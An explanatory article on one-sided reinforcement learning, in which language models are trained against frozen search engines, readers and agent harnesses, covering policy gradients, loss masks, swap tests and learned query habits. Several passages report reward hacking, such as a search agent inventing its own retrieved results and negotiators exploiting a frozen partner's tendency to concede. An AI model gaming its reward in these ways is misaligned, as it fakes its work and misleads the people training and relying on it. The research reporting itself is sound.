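# Co-adaptation of trained models to frozen tools and components

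## What does it mean to train a model around a fixed component?

Many AI systems let a language model call other software, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or sometimes a second model. Developers often train the language model while keeping the other software fixed, so only the language model adapts. This is a one-sided form of co-adaptation, the process by which parts of a system come to depend on each other's specific details.

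*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of this arrangement. It connected language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model gets a short instruction to reason first and, if it lacks a fact, to write a query between two markers. When the model writes the closing marker, the surrounding program sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the text so far. The model can then search again, up to a set number of times, or write an answer, which ends the episode.

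In one of their transcripts, the model was asked where Teide National Park and Garajonay National Park are. Its first query named both parks and returned a passage placing Garajonay in the Canary Islands. Its second query, about Teide alone, returned a passage placing that park on Tenerife. The model then answered "Canary Islands, Spain", which exactly matched the reference answer. The scoring rule gives credit only for an exact match, so good queries earn nothing by themselves. The rule can also reject a reasonable answer. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the model found a passage describing the record as self-titled and answered "Weezer", but it got no credit because the reference answer is "The Blue Album".

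A *component* is a separate part of the system that the model calls, in this example the search engine. The *interface* is whatever passes between the model and the component, here the marked query going out and the three passages coming back. A component is *frozen*, or fixed, if its weights and code stay the same while the model trains. The Wikipedia engine is fully frozen. A live web search is a borderline case, because the training run doesn't change it but its owner might change it partway through.

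The search engine contains a *retriever*, which picks documents for a query. BM25, an old and still common retriever, scores documents by the words they share with the query, so a search for "heart attack" can miss a page that only uses the term "myocardial infarction". E5, the retriever in Search-R1, was trained to turn queries and passages into lists of numbers. It looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's, so it can match the two phrases.

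The training method is *reinforcement learning*. The model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. The score is called the *reward*, which in Search-R1 is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output. Suppose the policy initially has a low probability of searching a second time after a half-useful result. If attempts with a second search end in right answers more often, that probability goes up. In Search-R1, the number of searches did rise during training. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the exact reference answer to 43.1% of questions, averaged over seven test sets. A model of the same size that received one batch of passages per question scored 30.4%, and one trained by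 reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 27.6%.

Training a model around a fixed component is *one-sided training*, in which the developer optimizes the model for the whole system's result while the component does not change.

An agent that spends an hour repairing a codebase needs more than a single tool like a search engine. The software surrounding the model is called the *harness*. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five parts: the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the tool interface, the format of returned results, context management (how much of the history the model sees and what the harness compresses), and the workflow. Two harnesses can offer the same file-editing tool under different names, or one can keep the full history while the other keeps a summary.

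The last term is *replaceability*. A component is replaceable if someone can exchange it for another with the same function without retraining the model. The retriever in Search-R1, for example, would be replaceable if replacing E5 with BM25 left the answers about as good. A swap test checks this by running the trained model unchanged with the substitute. Replaceability matters in practice because search providers update their engines and developers rewrite their harnesses.

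### Where the word "co-adaptation" comes from

In machine learning, the word "co-adaptation" is mostly associated with dropout, a training technique that Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They were worried about units in a network that are useful only in combination with several other specific units. Such a group can fit the training data very well and then do badly on new data. Dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability one half on every training example, so that no unit can rely on another particular unit being present. On a standard test of handwritten digit recognition, this cut a plain network's errors from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the input pixels. They compared dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of co-adapted genes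 and so makes a small change in the environment less likely to cause a large loss of fitness.

In a network trained with dropout, every unit is learning. When a model is trained with a frozen search engine such as E5, only the model learns, so "co-adaptation" is not strictly accurate. The model may pick up habits that help only with E5, while E5 works the same way whichever model writes the queries. The term is still useful because the symptom is the same: a component works well with the components it was trained with and worse with others.

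An experiment on image recognition suggests that when one component is frozen, training the other can fail to reach a good joint solution even though one exists. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained eight-layer networks on 500 categories of images, then froze the lower layers, reset the upper layers to random values and trained those again on the same task. The network recovered completely when only the first one or two layers were frozen, but not when the freeze extended to the middle layers, especially layer 4 or 5, even though upper layers that suited those exact lower layers had existed before the reset. When the lower layers were trained too, the loss disappeared. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had held "fragile co-adapted features" which the upper layers alone could not relearn. Layers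 of one network depend on each other far more closely than a language model and a search engine that exchange plain text, so losses of the same size are unlikely there.

Training both models at once can also cause problems. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to haggle in English over books, hats and balls with a partner model that imitated human negotiators. When both models updated, they drifted away from human language, so the researchers froze the partner, which kept the exchanges readable.

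It also gave the agent a fixed target. Before reinforcement learning the agent and its partner were evenly matched, at 5.4 points to 5.5 out of a possible 10; afterwards the agent won by 7.1 to 4.2. Against people recruited online its average went from 4.7 before to 4.3 after, and the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their goal-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which works better on the frozen partner than on people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. (A version that also planned ahead during the conversation did outscore its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, with still fewer deals.)

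### From black-box search to whole harnesses

The idea of training a network to use external software goes back at least to 2015. *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) listed databases, search engines and theorem verifiers as things a network might learn to use. It also pointed out that backpropagation, the usual way to train networks, can't train a network through such tools. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each internal number would change the final error, so it has to pass through every step in between. It can't pass through a search engine because a query is a string of words, which can't be changed by a tiny amount. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the outcome. Zaremba and Sutskever called the network the controller and described it as "the only part of the system which learns". Their experiments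 used simpler tasks, in which a controller moved along tapes of symbols and learned to copy or reverse a sequence.

Two years later, Nogueira and Cho (2017) used a real search engine in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, treating it as a black box that an agent learns to use. Their network sent the engine a query, then built a new one from words in the original query and the documents returned. The reward was recall, the share of the relevant documents that appeared in the top 40 results. One test set used clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with the Wikipedia article named after the answer as the document to find. On this set, using the search engine Lucene, recall was 23.4% for the raw clue and 33.7% for the best learned rewriting. An older query expansion method that needs no training examples already reached 30.5%, so reinforcement learning accounts for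 the smaller part of that gain. The network only had to find the document, not answer the question.

Language models took over the role in stages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu et al., 2025) describes the search systems that came before those trained with reinforcement learning. Some followed hand-written prompts that alternated between searching and reflecting. Others, such as Toolformer, learned by imitating text that already contained tool calls. Neither kind learned from whether its own searches ultimately succeeded.

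Search-R1 and *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang et al., 2025), which appeared the same month, both trained a model to use a fixed search engine. *R1-Searcher* did this in two stages. In the first, the model earned half a point for searching at least once and half a point for correct formatting, whether or not its answer was right. In the second, the search bonus was removed, the reward depended on word overlap with the reference answer, and the model lost two points for bad formatting. Without the first stage, one of the paper's two models skipped the search engine altogether and answered from memory.

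By 2026 the fixed component had grown from a retriever to an agent harness, which includes nearly everything between the model and its task. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phase of reinforcement learning in which the model uses the same harness as in deployment, working on real code repositories, in terminals and on mathematics problems. According to *ModHarness-RL* (2026), developers typically hard-code the harness for one task and leave it unchanged throughout training. That paper instead proposes alternating between updating the model's weights and revising the harness.

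### Skill, fit and exploitation

A model that scores higher after such training may have learned quite different things. One is general skill at using that kind of tool, such as splitting the question about the two national parks into two searches, which would help with almost any search engine. R1-Searcher, which trained on a local copy of Wikipedia, even did better with Google than with the local engine, though Google is also the richer source.

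A model trained around a fixed component can also become fitted to the particulars of that one tool. *CHART* (2026), a paper on search agents, reports a clear case. After training in one fixed harness, a model sent several queries at once on 91% of its turns. It did so on 45% of turns in other harnesses that still called for parallel queries, and on 2% in harnesses that did not. The drop to 2% might only reflect the missing instruction, but the drop to 45% is harder to explain that way because the instruction was still there. For coding agents, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two forms of the problem. A model can depend on the order in which its harness puts together the history, or on the harness to signal when to reflect and when to stop.

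The remaining possibility is exploitation, where the model earns reward through a flaw or side effect of the component rather than its intended function. While Song and colleagues were tuning their reward, the model sometimes made up its own search results by filling in the space reserved for retrieved documents without having sent a query, and they had to tighten the formatting rules to forbid it. The negotiating agent's repeated demands are arguably exploitation too, because the frozen partner was meant to stand in for a human and its tendency to give way was a defect in that role.

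Reward rises during training in all of these cases, so the training curve can't be used to tell them apart, and a single run can produce a mixture of them. Bai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it in harness configurations it had not seen in training. On one benchmark of office-style tasks, training in a single harness raised its score from 18.1% to 37.3%, so much of what it learned did carry over. Training across 18 harnesses raised the score to 52.8%. With another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the gap between single-harness and 18-harness training was smaller (43.8% against 49.1%). Some developers now plan for the problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training in one harness may tie a model's strategies to that harness, and uses many small harnesses instead, but this warning explains a design choice and does not measure the effect. How much skill, fit and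 exploitation a training run produces is a separate empirical question for each kind of component, from a retriever to a second model.

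## How does a model adapt to a component it cannot change?

A search agent's attempt at a question mixes text that the model writes with text that the search engine returns. Training has to improve what the model writes without changing the engine. A fairly short derivation shows why the engine can stay a black box and why the model ends up suited to that particular engine.

### The objective

For Search-R1, Jin and colleagues wrote the goal of training as an average reward minus a penalty:

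maximize E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(y | x; R) ‖ π₀(y | x; R) )

In this formula, x is a question from the training set, and y is the whole transcript that follows, including the passages the engine R returned. The policy π is the model with its current weights, so π(y | x; R) is the probability that the model and engine together produce y. The reward r is the exact-match score, 1 or 0. E is the average over questions and the transcripts they lead to. Without the penalty, the objective would be the share of questions the system answers correctly.

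The penalty compares the policy with π₀, a fixed reference model, which is normally the model before this training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every transcript the same probability, and it grows when the policy favours transcripts that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Jin and colleagues set it to 0.001, which is low enough for the policy to move quite far from π₀ if doing so raises the reward enough.

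### From the objective to an update

To see what the engine contributes, split the transcript into a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on up to a final aₙ. Each a is a stretch of text from the model (some reasoning and a query, or the final answer), and each o is what the engine returned. *VerlTool* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with tools, uses the same notation. Let hₜ stand for everything in the transcript before aₜ. The probability of the transcript is then a product of alternating factors:

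P(y) = π(a₁ | h₁) · R(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · R(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · … · π(aₙ | hₙ)

In the example about the two national parks, the first factor is the probability that the model writes a query naming both parks. The second is the probability that the engine returns those three passages for that query. The second factor is 1 if the engine always returns the same results for the same query, but the argument also works for an engine with some randomness.

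Taking logarithms turns the product into two sums, one for the model's choices and one for the engine's responses:

log P(y) = Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σ log R(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Training requires the gradient, written ∇, which lists how much a quantity would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly. Only the first sum depends on the weights. The chance that the engine returns a given passage for a given query is the same whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the second sum is zero. The weights do affect which passages come back, but only by changing which queries the model sends, and the first sum already accounts for that.

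The average reward is the sum, over all possible transcripts, of P(y) times r(y). The reward for a given transcript doesn't depend on the weights either, so only P(y) changes. A standard identity from calculus, ∇P = P · ∇log P, turns the result back into an average:

∇E(r) = Σ r(y) · ∇P(y) = Σ P(y) · r(y) · ∇log P(y) = E( r(y) · Σ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) )

The last expression is the *policy gradient*, and a computer can estimate it from samples. It runs the model with the engine many times, works out for each transcript which change in the weights would make the model's own choices more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. This requires no knowledge of how the engine works. In the Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, Ma calls it lucky that the environment's terms drop out, because nobody would know how to evaluate them.

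The penalty simplifies in the same way. It depends on the ratio of the transcript's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The engine's factors are the same in both probabilities, so they cancel, and the penalty depends only on the text the model wrote.

The derivation assumes only that the component doesn't contain the weights being trained. If a search company updated its index halfway through a run, the formula would still hold, although the model would then be adapting to a different engine. The formula would fail if the component were a second copy of the model, updated along with the first, because the second sum would then also depend on those weights.

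Estimates from raw rewards are noisy, so practical methods first subtract a *baseline*, a guess at the typical reward. Ma gives an example in which the reward is either 1,001 or 998, with equal probability, and the corresponding weight changes are z and −z. The raw estimates are then 1,001z and −998z. Subtracting 1,000 from each reward changes them to z and 2z, which have the same average (1.5z) but far less scatter. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*. PPO, the default method in Search-R1, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO, a common alternative, uses the average reward over several attempts at the same question. Both methods also limit how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of any one token (a word or piece of a word).

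*ECHO*, a paper on command-line agents (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), describes how GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt. When an attempt succeeds, its pointless queries therefore become more likely along with its useful ones. This mostly averages out over many attempts, except for habits that happen to correlate with success on one engine.

The engine supplies no derivatives, but its passages affect every update. They are part of hₜ, the text the model conditions its next choice on, and they largely determine whether the attempt earns a reward. In an extreme case, reported in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with an engine that returned random passages soon stopped searching. Smaller differences, such as the number of passages returned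 per query, also matter. In the Search-R1 team's tests, the trained models averaged 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. The team suspects that one passage too often misses the relevant fact, while five add so much irrelevant text that the model learns to rely less on what it retrieves.

### Why trainers mask the component's output

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including passages it didn't write, so it is easy to get the policy gradient wrong. If the training program treats the transcript as one long string, it will add up the gradients for all the tokens, including those from the search engine, which the correct formula leaves out. The extra terms would train the model to recite the retrieved passages after a successful attempt and to assign them lower probability after one with a negative advantage, neither of which is related to writing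 a better query.

The remedy is a *loss mask*, a list with a 1 for each token the model wrote and a 0 for each token that came from elsewhere. The training program multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by its entry in the list. The masked tokens stay in the model's context, where later steps can use them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, says the mask also keeps training from rewarding the model for memorizing the contents of particular databases.

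*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the rule as simple to state but easy to get wrong. It recommends building the mask piece by piece as the transcript grows, and having the program halt if the mask and the transcript differ in length or if no model tokens are left. Some of the text to mask doesn't look like tool output. In Search-R1, when the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the surrounding program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." Although this is in the first person, the model didn't write it, so by the same rule it should be masked.

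Search-R1 tests the mask directly. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% and 26.2%. Jin and colleagues call the improvement consistent, and the larger model did improve on all seven test sets. The smaller one did slightly better without the mask on two of them, though its scores there were very low either way. The effect is large: the larger model's gain of 8.8 points is more than two thirds of its lead over the version that received one batch of passages per question.

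Tool output is usually masked from the policy gradient, but a model can still benefit from learning to predict it separately. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the mask and added a second training term, in which the model predicts what the terminal will print after each command, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This lets the model learn from failures, which made up more than 85% of attempts in many of their training batches. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 2.7% to 5.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained the models in a minimal harness and tested them in a different one, so the gain carried over to at least one other harness.

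The second term needs a small weight. At four times the chosen weight, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. The model can't change the terminal, but it can make the terminal's output more predictable by choosing different commands.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea earlier in training, while the model is still imitating recorded transcripts. Models that also learned to predict the terminal's output were at first no better than models that imitated only the commands. After ordinary GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict output solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench tasks on the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the commands-only model. At 8 billion parameters, the model that had learned to predict output did worse on the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved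 more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

Zhang and colleagues also tried Shrivastava's extra term on the 8-billion-parameter model that had imitated only commands, and its first-attempt score fell from 12.3% to 9.6%. In Shrivastava's own experiments, a model that started from expert demonstrations barely improved on Terminal-Bench (7.6% to 7.9%) but improved clearly on 100 tasks held out from the training collection (63.5% to 73.1%). The extra term can therefore help a model that has already learned from experts, though the evidence is weak on Terminal-Bench.

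### The best response to one component

In game theory, a *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) defines it as the optimal policy for the ordinary decision problem that one player faces when the other players are held fixed. One-sided training has the same structure, with the component as the other player, and the policy gradient pushes the model towards the best response to that component.

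A component that doesn't change during training can be treated as part of the environment, whether it is a tool or an opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) uses this approach to train an attacker against a victim with a fixed policy. The attacker can learn to beat the victim without access to its internals. A model trained with a frozen search engine faces the same mathematical problem. Whether it learns to use the engine skilfully or learns a trick depends on which earns more reward.

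Two models that learn together can invent a code, for instance by coming to treat a meaningless string as the name of an island. A model can't do this with a frozen component, because the component keeps handling the string as it always did. The negotiating models of Lewis and colleagues drifted away from English only when both were learning.

A model can exploit any regularity in a fixed component, including ones the component's developers never intended. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) trained negotiators against a fixed imitation of a human partner. The imitation often gave in after a few turns of insistence, so a negotiator rewarded for getting the best deal learned never to budge, much like the one Lewis and colleagues trained. Another negotiator, trained with the same kind of partner but rewarded for keeping the conversation going, learned to ask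 questions and delay making an offer. The best response depends on the reward as well as the component.

Training moves towards the best response but may not reach it. The penalty somewhat limits how far the policy moves, and the policy gradient can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces occasionally. Jin and colleagues saw this when they trained a reasoning-specialized model to search. It rarely wrote a valid search call early in training, so there was little successful searching to reinforce. With GRPO it ended at an average of 10.0%, while a general-purpose model of the same size, trained in the same way, reached 42.0%. With PPO the specialized model did learn to search, though slowly, and reached 34.4%.

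### A worked example with two engines

Suppose a model can phrase its searches as questions or as strings of keywords. In this invented example, questions lead to a right answer 50% of the time with engine A, and keywords 70%. With engine B, questions succeed 60% of the time and keywords 30%. Before training, the model uses each style half the time, so it answers correctly 60% of the time with A and 45% with B.

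Let p be the probability of a keyword query, controlled by a single weight θ through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start, θ is 0 and p is 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for a keyword query and −p for a plain one, so the initial gradients are +0.5 and −0.5.

The model now trains with engine A on a batch of 100 attempts. On average, 50 of them use keywords and 35 of those succeed, while 50 use plain queries and 25 of those succeed. The failures have a reward of zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. The estimated gradient is (35 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.05. With a step size of 1, θ goes from 0 to 0.05 and p from 50% to about 51.2%. The model's score with A rises from 60% to 60.25%, and its score with B, which played no part in the calculation, falls from 45% to about 44.6%.

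The same thing happens at every later step. Without a penalty, p approaches 100% and the model's score approaches 70% with A and 30% with B, compared with 45% with B before training. If training had used B from the start, the first gradient would have been −0.075, and the model would have ended up using only plain queries, scoring 50% with A and 60% with B.

A penalty softens this. If the reference model is the untrained one, the optimal odds of a keyword query on engine A are e^(0.2/β) to 1, where 0.2 is the difference between the two success rates. With β at 0.1, the model should use keywords about 88% of the time, and it would score about 68% with A and 34% with B. With β at 0.001, as in Search-R1, the optimum is all but indistinguishable from keywords every time. (A real transcript involves hundreds of choices and not one, so the figures don't carry over directly.)

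Training on both engines doesn't automatically produce a compromise. If each attempt uses A or B with equal probability and the model can't tell which, plain queries succeed 55% of the time on average and keywords 50%. The model will therefore learn to use plain queries and score 50% with A and 60% with B, the same as if it had trained on B alone. If more than 60% of attempts used A, keywords would have the higher average and the model would learn to use them instead.

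A model that can tell the engines apart can use keywords with A and plain queries with B, reaching 70% and 60% respectively. It might recognize each engine from the layout of the results or from a line in its instructions.

| Model | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 45% |
| Trained on A | 70% | 30% |
| Trained on B | 50% | 60% |
| Trained equally on both, can't tell them apart | 50% | 60% |
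| Trained equally on both, can tell them apart | 70% | 60% |

With the plain policy gradient, a model that is strongly fitted to one engine is slow to start adapting to another. In the example, the initial gradient for engine B was −0.075. For a model that already uses keywords 99% of the time, it is about −0.003, some 25 times smaller, because the model rarely tries plain queries and so gets little feedback on them.

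### Swap tests and their controls

A swap test measures the *swap cost*, which is a model's score with the component it was trained with minus its score with the replacement, without any change to the model. For the model trained with A, the swap cost is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points.

A similar, earlier test comes from games in which several agents learn at once. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained pairs of agents in separate runs under identical conditions, then combined partners from different runs. In one simple game, pairs that had learned together scored 30.44 on average and the mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. In two other games the mixed pairs lost nothing, presumably because those games don't require coordination. Both partners had been learning, so the losses reflect adaptation on both sides, whereas in a swap test with a frozen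 component they reflect adaptation by the model only.

The drop in score after swapping engine A for engine B doesn't show how much of the loss comes from training, since B might be a worse engine. One way to control for this is to run the untrained model with both engines. In the example, the untrained model loses 15 points when it moves from A to B, so training accounts for the other 25 points of the trained model's loss. This control also shows whether training on A lowered the model's score with B. In the example it did, since the trained model scores 30% with B and the untrained model scores 45%.

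Something like this may have happened to one of the models that Bai and colleagues trained in a single harness. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.8% on a benchmark of professional tasks when run through Anthropic's Claude Code, a harness it had not trained with. The untrained model scored 6.8%. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the trained model did better in most of their other comparisons. Still, without the untrained model's score, a reader could easily mistake the 5.8% for skill that had carried over to the new harness.

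The other control is a model trained with the replacement, B. It scores 60% with B, which is the best result possible with that engine. This divides the drop from 70% to 30% after the swap into two parts. Ten points are lost because the best possible result is lower with B than with A, and retraining cannot recover them. The other 30 points are lost because the original model was fitted to A rather than B.

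This second control matters most when the swap cost looks harmless. Suppose keyword queries succeed 70% of the time with an engine C, and plain queries 90%. The model trained on A, which writes keyword queries, would score 70% with C, the same as before, so its swap cost would be zero. But it would score 20 points lower than a model trained on C could. Swap costs can also be negative. In Jin and colleagues' tests, search agents trained on BM25 or E5 generally did better after a switch to Google. The comparison had no Google-trained model, so it can't show how much better they might have done with Google in training.

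When a component is swapped, the part of the performance loss that comes from the model's fit to the old component depends on how much the best responses to the two components differ, and on how much that difference lowers performance with the replacement. If keyword queries also worked better than plain ones with B, scoring 55% against 40%, the score of a model trained on A would fall 15 points to 55% after the switch. Retraining on B would recover none of that loss, because the model would already be using the better kind of query. Most of what makes a good query is probably the same for two search engines for English text, even if one matches words and the other matches meanings. Two harnesses can require incompatible responses, because a call that uses a tool's old name may fail in a harness that has renamed the tool.

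## What habits does a model pick up from one particular tool?

A search engine accepts almost any string of words as a query, so a model trained with one has a lot of freedom in what it writes. In an early experiment, *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) studied in unusual detail how a model uses that freedom. They trained a model to reword quiz questions for a *reader*, a fixed network that finds the answer to a question in a given text, and then examined the wording the model had learned.

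### A question rewriter and its fixed reader

The reader was BiDAF, one of the best networks for the task at the time. Buck and colleagues first trained it on SearchQA, a collection of over 140,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, each with its answer and text snippets from Google's results. The clues have no capitals or common words, so a clue about the count who wrote "War and Peace" and influenced Gandhi reads "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". BiDAF received the clue and the first ten snippets, and picked out the text most likely to be the answer. Buck and colleagues then kept its weights fixed.

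The rewriter started as a translation model. It learned to turn one English question into another by training on United Nations documents in six languages, and then on about 1.5 million pairs of English paraphrases. Buck and colleagues then trained it with policy gradients. The rewriter reworded a clue, BiDAF answered the new version from the same snippets, and the reward was the F1 score, a measure of word overlap between BiDAF's answer and the correct one. Because the snippets stayed the same, the rewriter could only change which part of them BiDAF picked.

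The full system sends 20 rewrites of each clue to BiDAF, and another trained network selects one of the answers. Buck and colleagues report a gain of 11.4 points in F1 over BiDAF with the original clues, although the test scores in their results table, 34.6 and 45.6, differ by 11.0. Most of this gain doesn't depend on adapting to BiDAF. The system reached 42.9 using the rewriter from before reinforcement learning and a selector trained for it. Even a simple method that sent 20 subsets of the clue's words to BiDAF reached 42.8.

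The score for a single rewrite is a better measure of what the rewriter learned about BiDAF. Before reinforcement learning, its top rewrite scored 31.0, lower than the original clue's 34.6. Training with BiDAF raised the rewrite's score by 5.8 points to 36.8, only 2.2 points above the original clue.

In some training runs, the rewriter settled on one meaningless question and sent it for every clue. It still earned a fair reward, because BiDAF can often guess a plausible answer from the snippets alone. Buck and colleagues usually prevented this by adding a term to the objective that encourages the rewriter to keep trying several wordings.

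### What the rewrites looked like

Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter turned a clue about Gandhi into "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards, it turned the same clue into "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" and a clue asking which state contains the Cleveland Peninsula into "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state?"

A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), compared the clues with the top rewrites from before and after reinforcement learning.

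| | Original clue | Rewrite before reinforcement learning | Rewrite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Average uses of each word within a question | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Begins "What is name" | never | 9 rewrites | 99.8% |
| BiDAF's F1 score on the test set | 34.6 | 31.0 | 36.8 |

The rewrites also became less fluent. A separate language model gave the early rewrites a higher probability than the clues, and the later ones a lower probability than both. About one in eight of the later rewrites contained variants of the same word, such as a singular and its plural. Some contained made-up words, such as "densey" for "dense".

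Buck and colleagues suggest a reason for each of these habits. BiDAF builds part of its representation of a word from the word's letters, so its representations of "densey" and "dense" are probably similar. Its attention mechanism compares each word of the question with each word of the text, so a repeated word has more chances to match. They also suspect that BiDAF does little reading comprehension and mostly ranks snippets by how well they match the question, in which case good grammar wouldn't help. They find "What is name" puzzling and speculate that it's related to the answers, nearly all of which are names of some kind.

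These explanations of the measured counts are conjectures drawn from BiDAF's design. Giving the same rewrites to a version of BiDAF without the letter-based part could test the explanation for "densey". The phrase "What is name" may instead have spread without being useful, because it was common in successful rewrites early on and this training tended to settle on a single output.

These results qualify something from the negotiation experiment of Lewis and colleagues, where freezing the partner kept the exchanges readable. BiDAF was frozen too, and the rewriter's English got worse anyway. Freezing a component prevents an invented code, but it doesn't stop the model from dropping whatever the component ignores. (Developers can add a reward for fluent queries, which has costs of its own.)

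### Which habits would carry over?

Choosing informative words should help with nearly any search engine or reader. After training with BiDAF, the rewrites contained rarer, more informative words than the clues. But the rewriter already tended to use rarer words before that training, so BiDAF doesn't fully explain the habit. The earlier tendency probably arose because the rewriter's previous training material was so different from quiz clues.

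Adding variants of a word helps with any system that needs an exact match, since the text may say "poems" where the clue says "poem". Many BM25 engines already reduce words to their stems, so adding variants would help little there. The effect of repeating a word also depends on the engine. An engine that adds up a score for each word in the query will usually count a repeated word twice, so repetition is a crude but effective way to mark a word as important. The effect is harder to predict with an engine that turns the whole query into one list of numbers.

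BM25 would find no page containing "densey", so the word would be wasted and the original "dense" lost. "What is name" would probably do slight harm, because the engine would favour pages containing "name". Buck and colleagues report the rewriter's scores only with BiDAF, so these judgements are based on how search engines work, not on a test with BiDAF swapped for another tool.

### Queries shaped by one search engine

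It is better to compare versions of the same model trained with different components. Wu, Luan and colleagues (2021) did this in *CONQRR* with a model that rewrites questions from a conversation. A question like "Who won?" gives too little context for a search engine to find the right passage, so the model has to add what is missing from earlier turns. They trained one version with BM25 and another with a dense retriever, which compares lists of numbers, as E5 does. Training rewarded each version when its retriever ranked the right passage first among a small set of candidates.

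On the largest group of test conversations, a model that had only learned to imitate human rewrites wrote queries averaging 10.9 tokens. Training with BM25 left the average almost unchanged at 11.2, while training with the dense retriever more than doubled it to 28.2. The longer queries also had a larger share of their words in common with the right passage (51.1%, against 40.2% for the BM25 version).

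The comparison between the two runs isn't a clean one. Training with BM25 was unstable from the usual starting point, so Wu and colleagues started that run from a model that had seen only a tenth of the human rewrites. They also used a simplified BM25 during training, for speed. Neither change seems likely to account for a difference of 17 tokens.

The difference disappeared when Wu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate human rewrites, giving imitation a weight of 0.01 in the training objective and the reward a weight of 0.99. The queries then averaged 12.1 tokens with either retriever, the same as the human rewrites.

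That small change came with a lower overall score. The researchers scored each version by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right passage comes first, one half if it comes second, and so on, averaged over questions. With the dense retriever, reward alone scored 0.418 over the whole test set and the mixture scored 0.395. On conversations from a source that was absent from training, the mixture scored highest at 0.361, followed by the model that only imitated people at 0.343 and reward alone at 0.327. BM25 showed the same pattern, except that the mixture and pure imitation were about level on the unfamiliar conversations. So the version that had moved furthest from human wording did best on familiar material and worst on unfamiliar material. Since the retriever was the same throughout, this shows fit to the training conversations as well as to the engine.

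Dense retrievers don't always work better with long queries, nor BM25 with short ones, so length is too coarse a description of what suits an engine. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) tested language models that rewrote queries from instructions alone, with no training on a particular engine. The rewrites, some of which added whole invented passages, helped BM25 the most. Gains were moderate with a dense retriever called BGE, where the extra text sometimes blurred the query. With SPLADE++, which matches words using learned weights, the original query was often still the best. The extra words in CONQRR came from the conversation and were mostly relevant, which may explain why they helped a dense retriever.

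The habit of splitting a question into several searches can help with one retriever and hurt with another. Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When should I search more*, tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. When DeepSeek-V3.1 split questions as instructed, the share of relevant documents in the top ten rose from 74.8% to 82.5% with the dense retriever ANCE, but fell from 88.9% to 86.6% with BM25.

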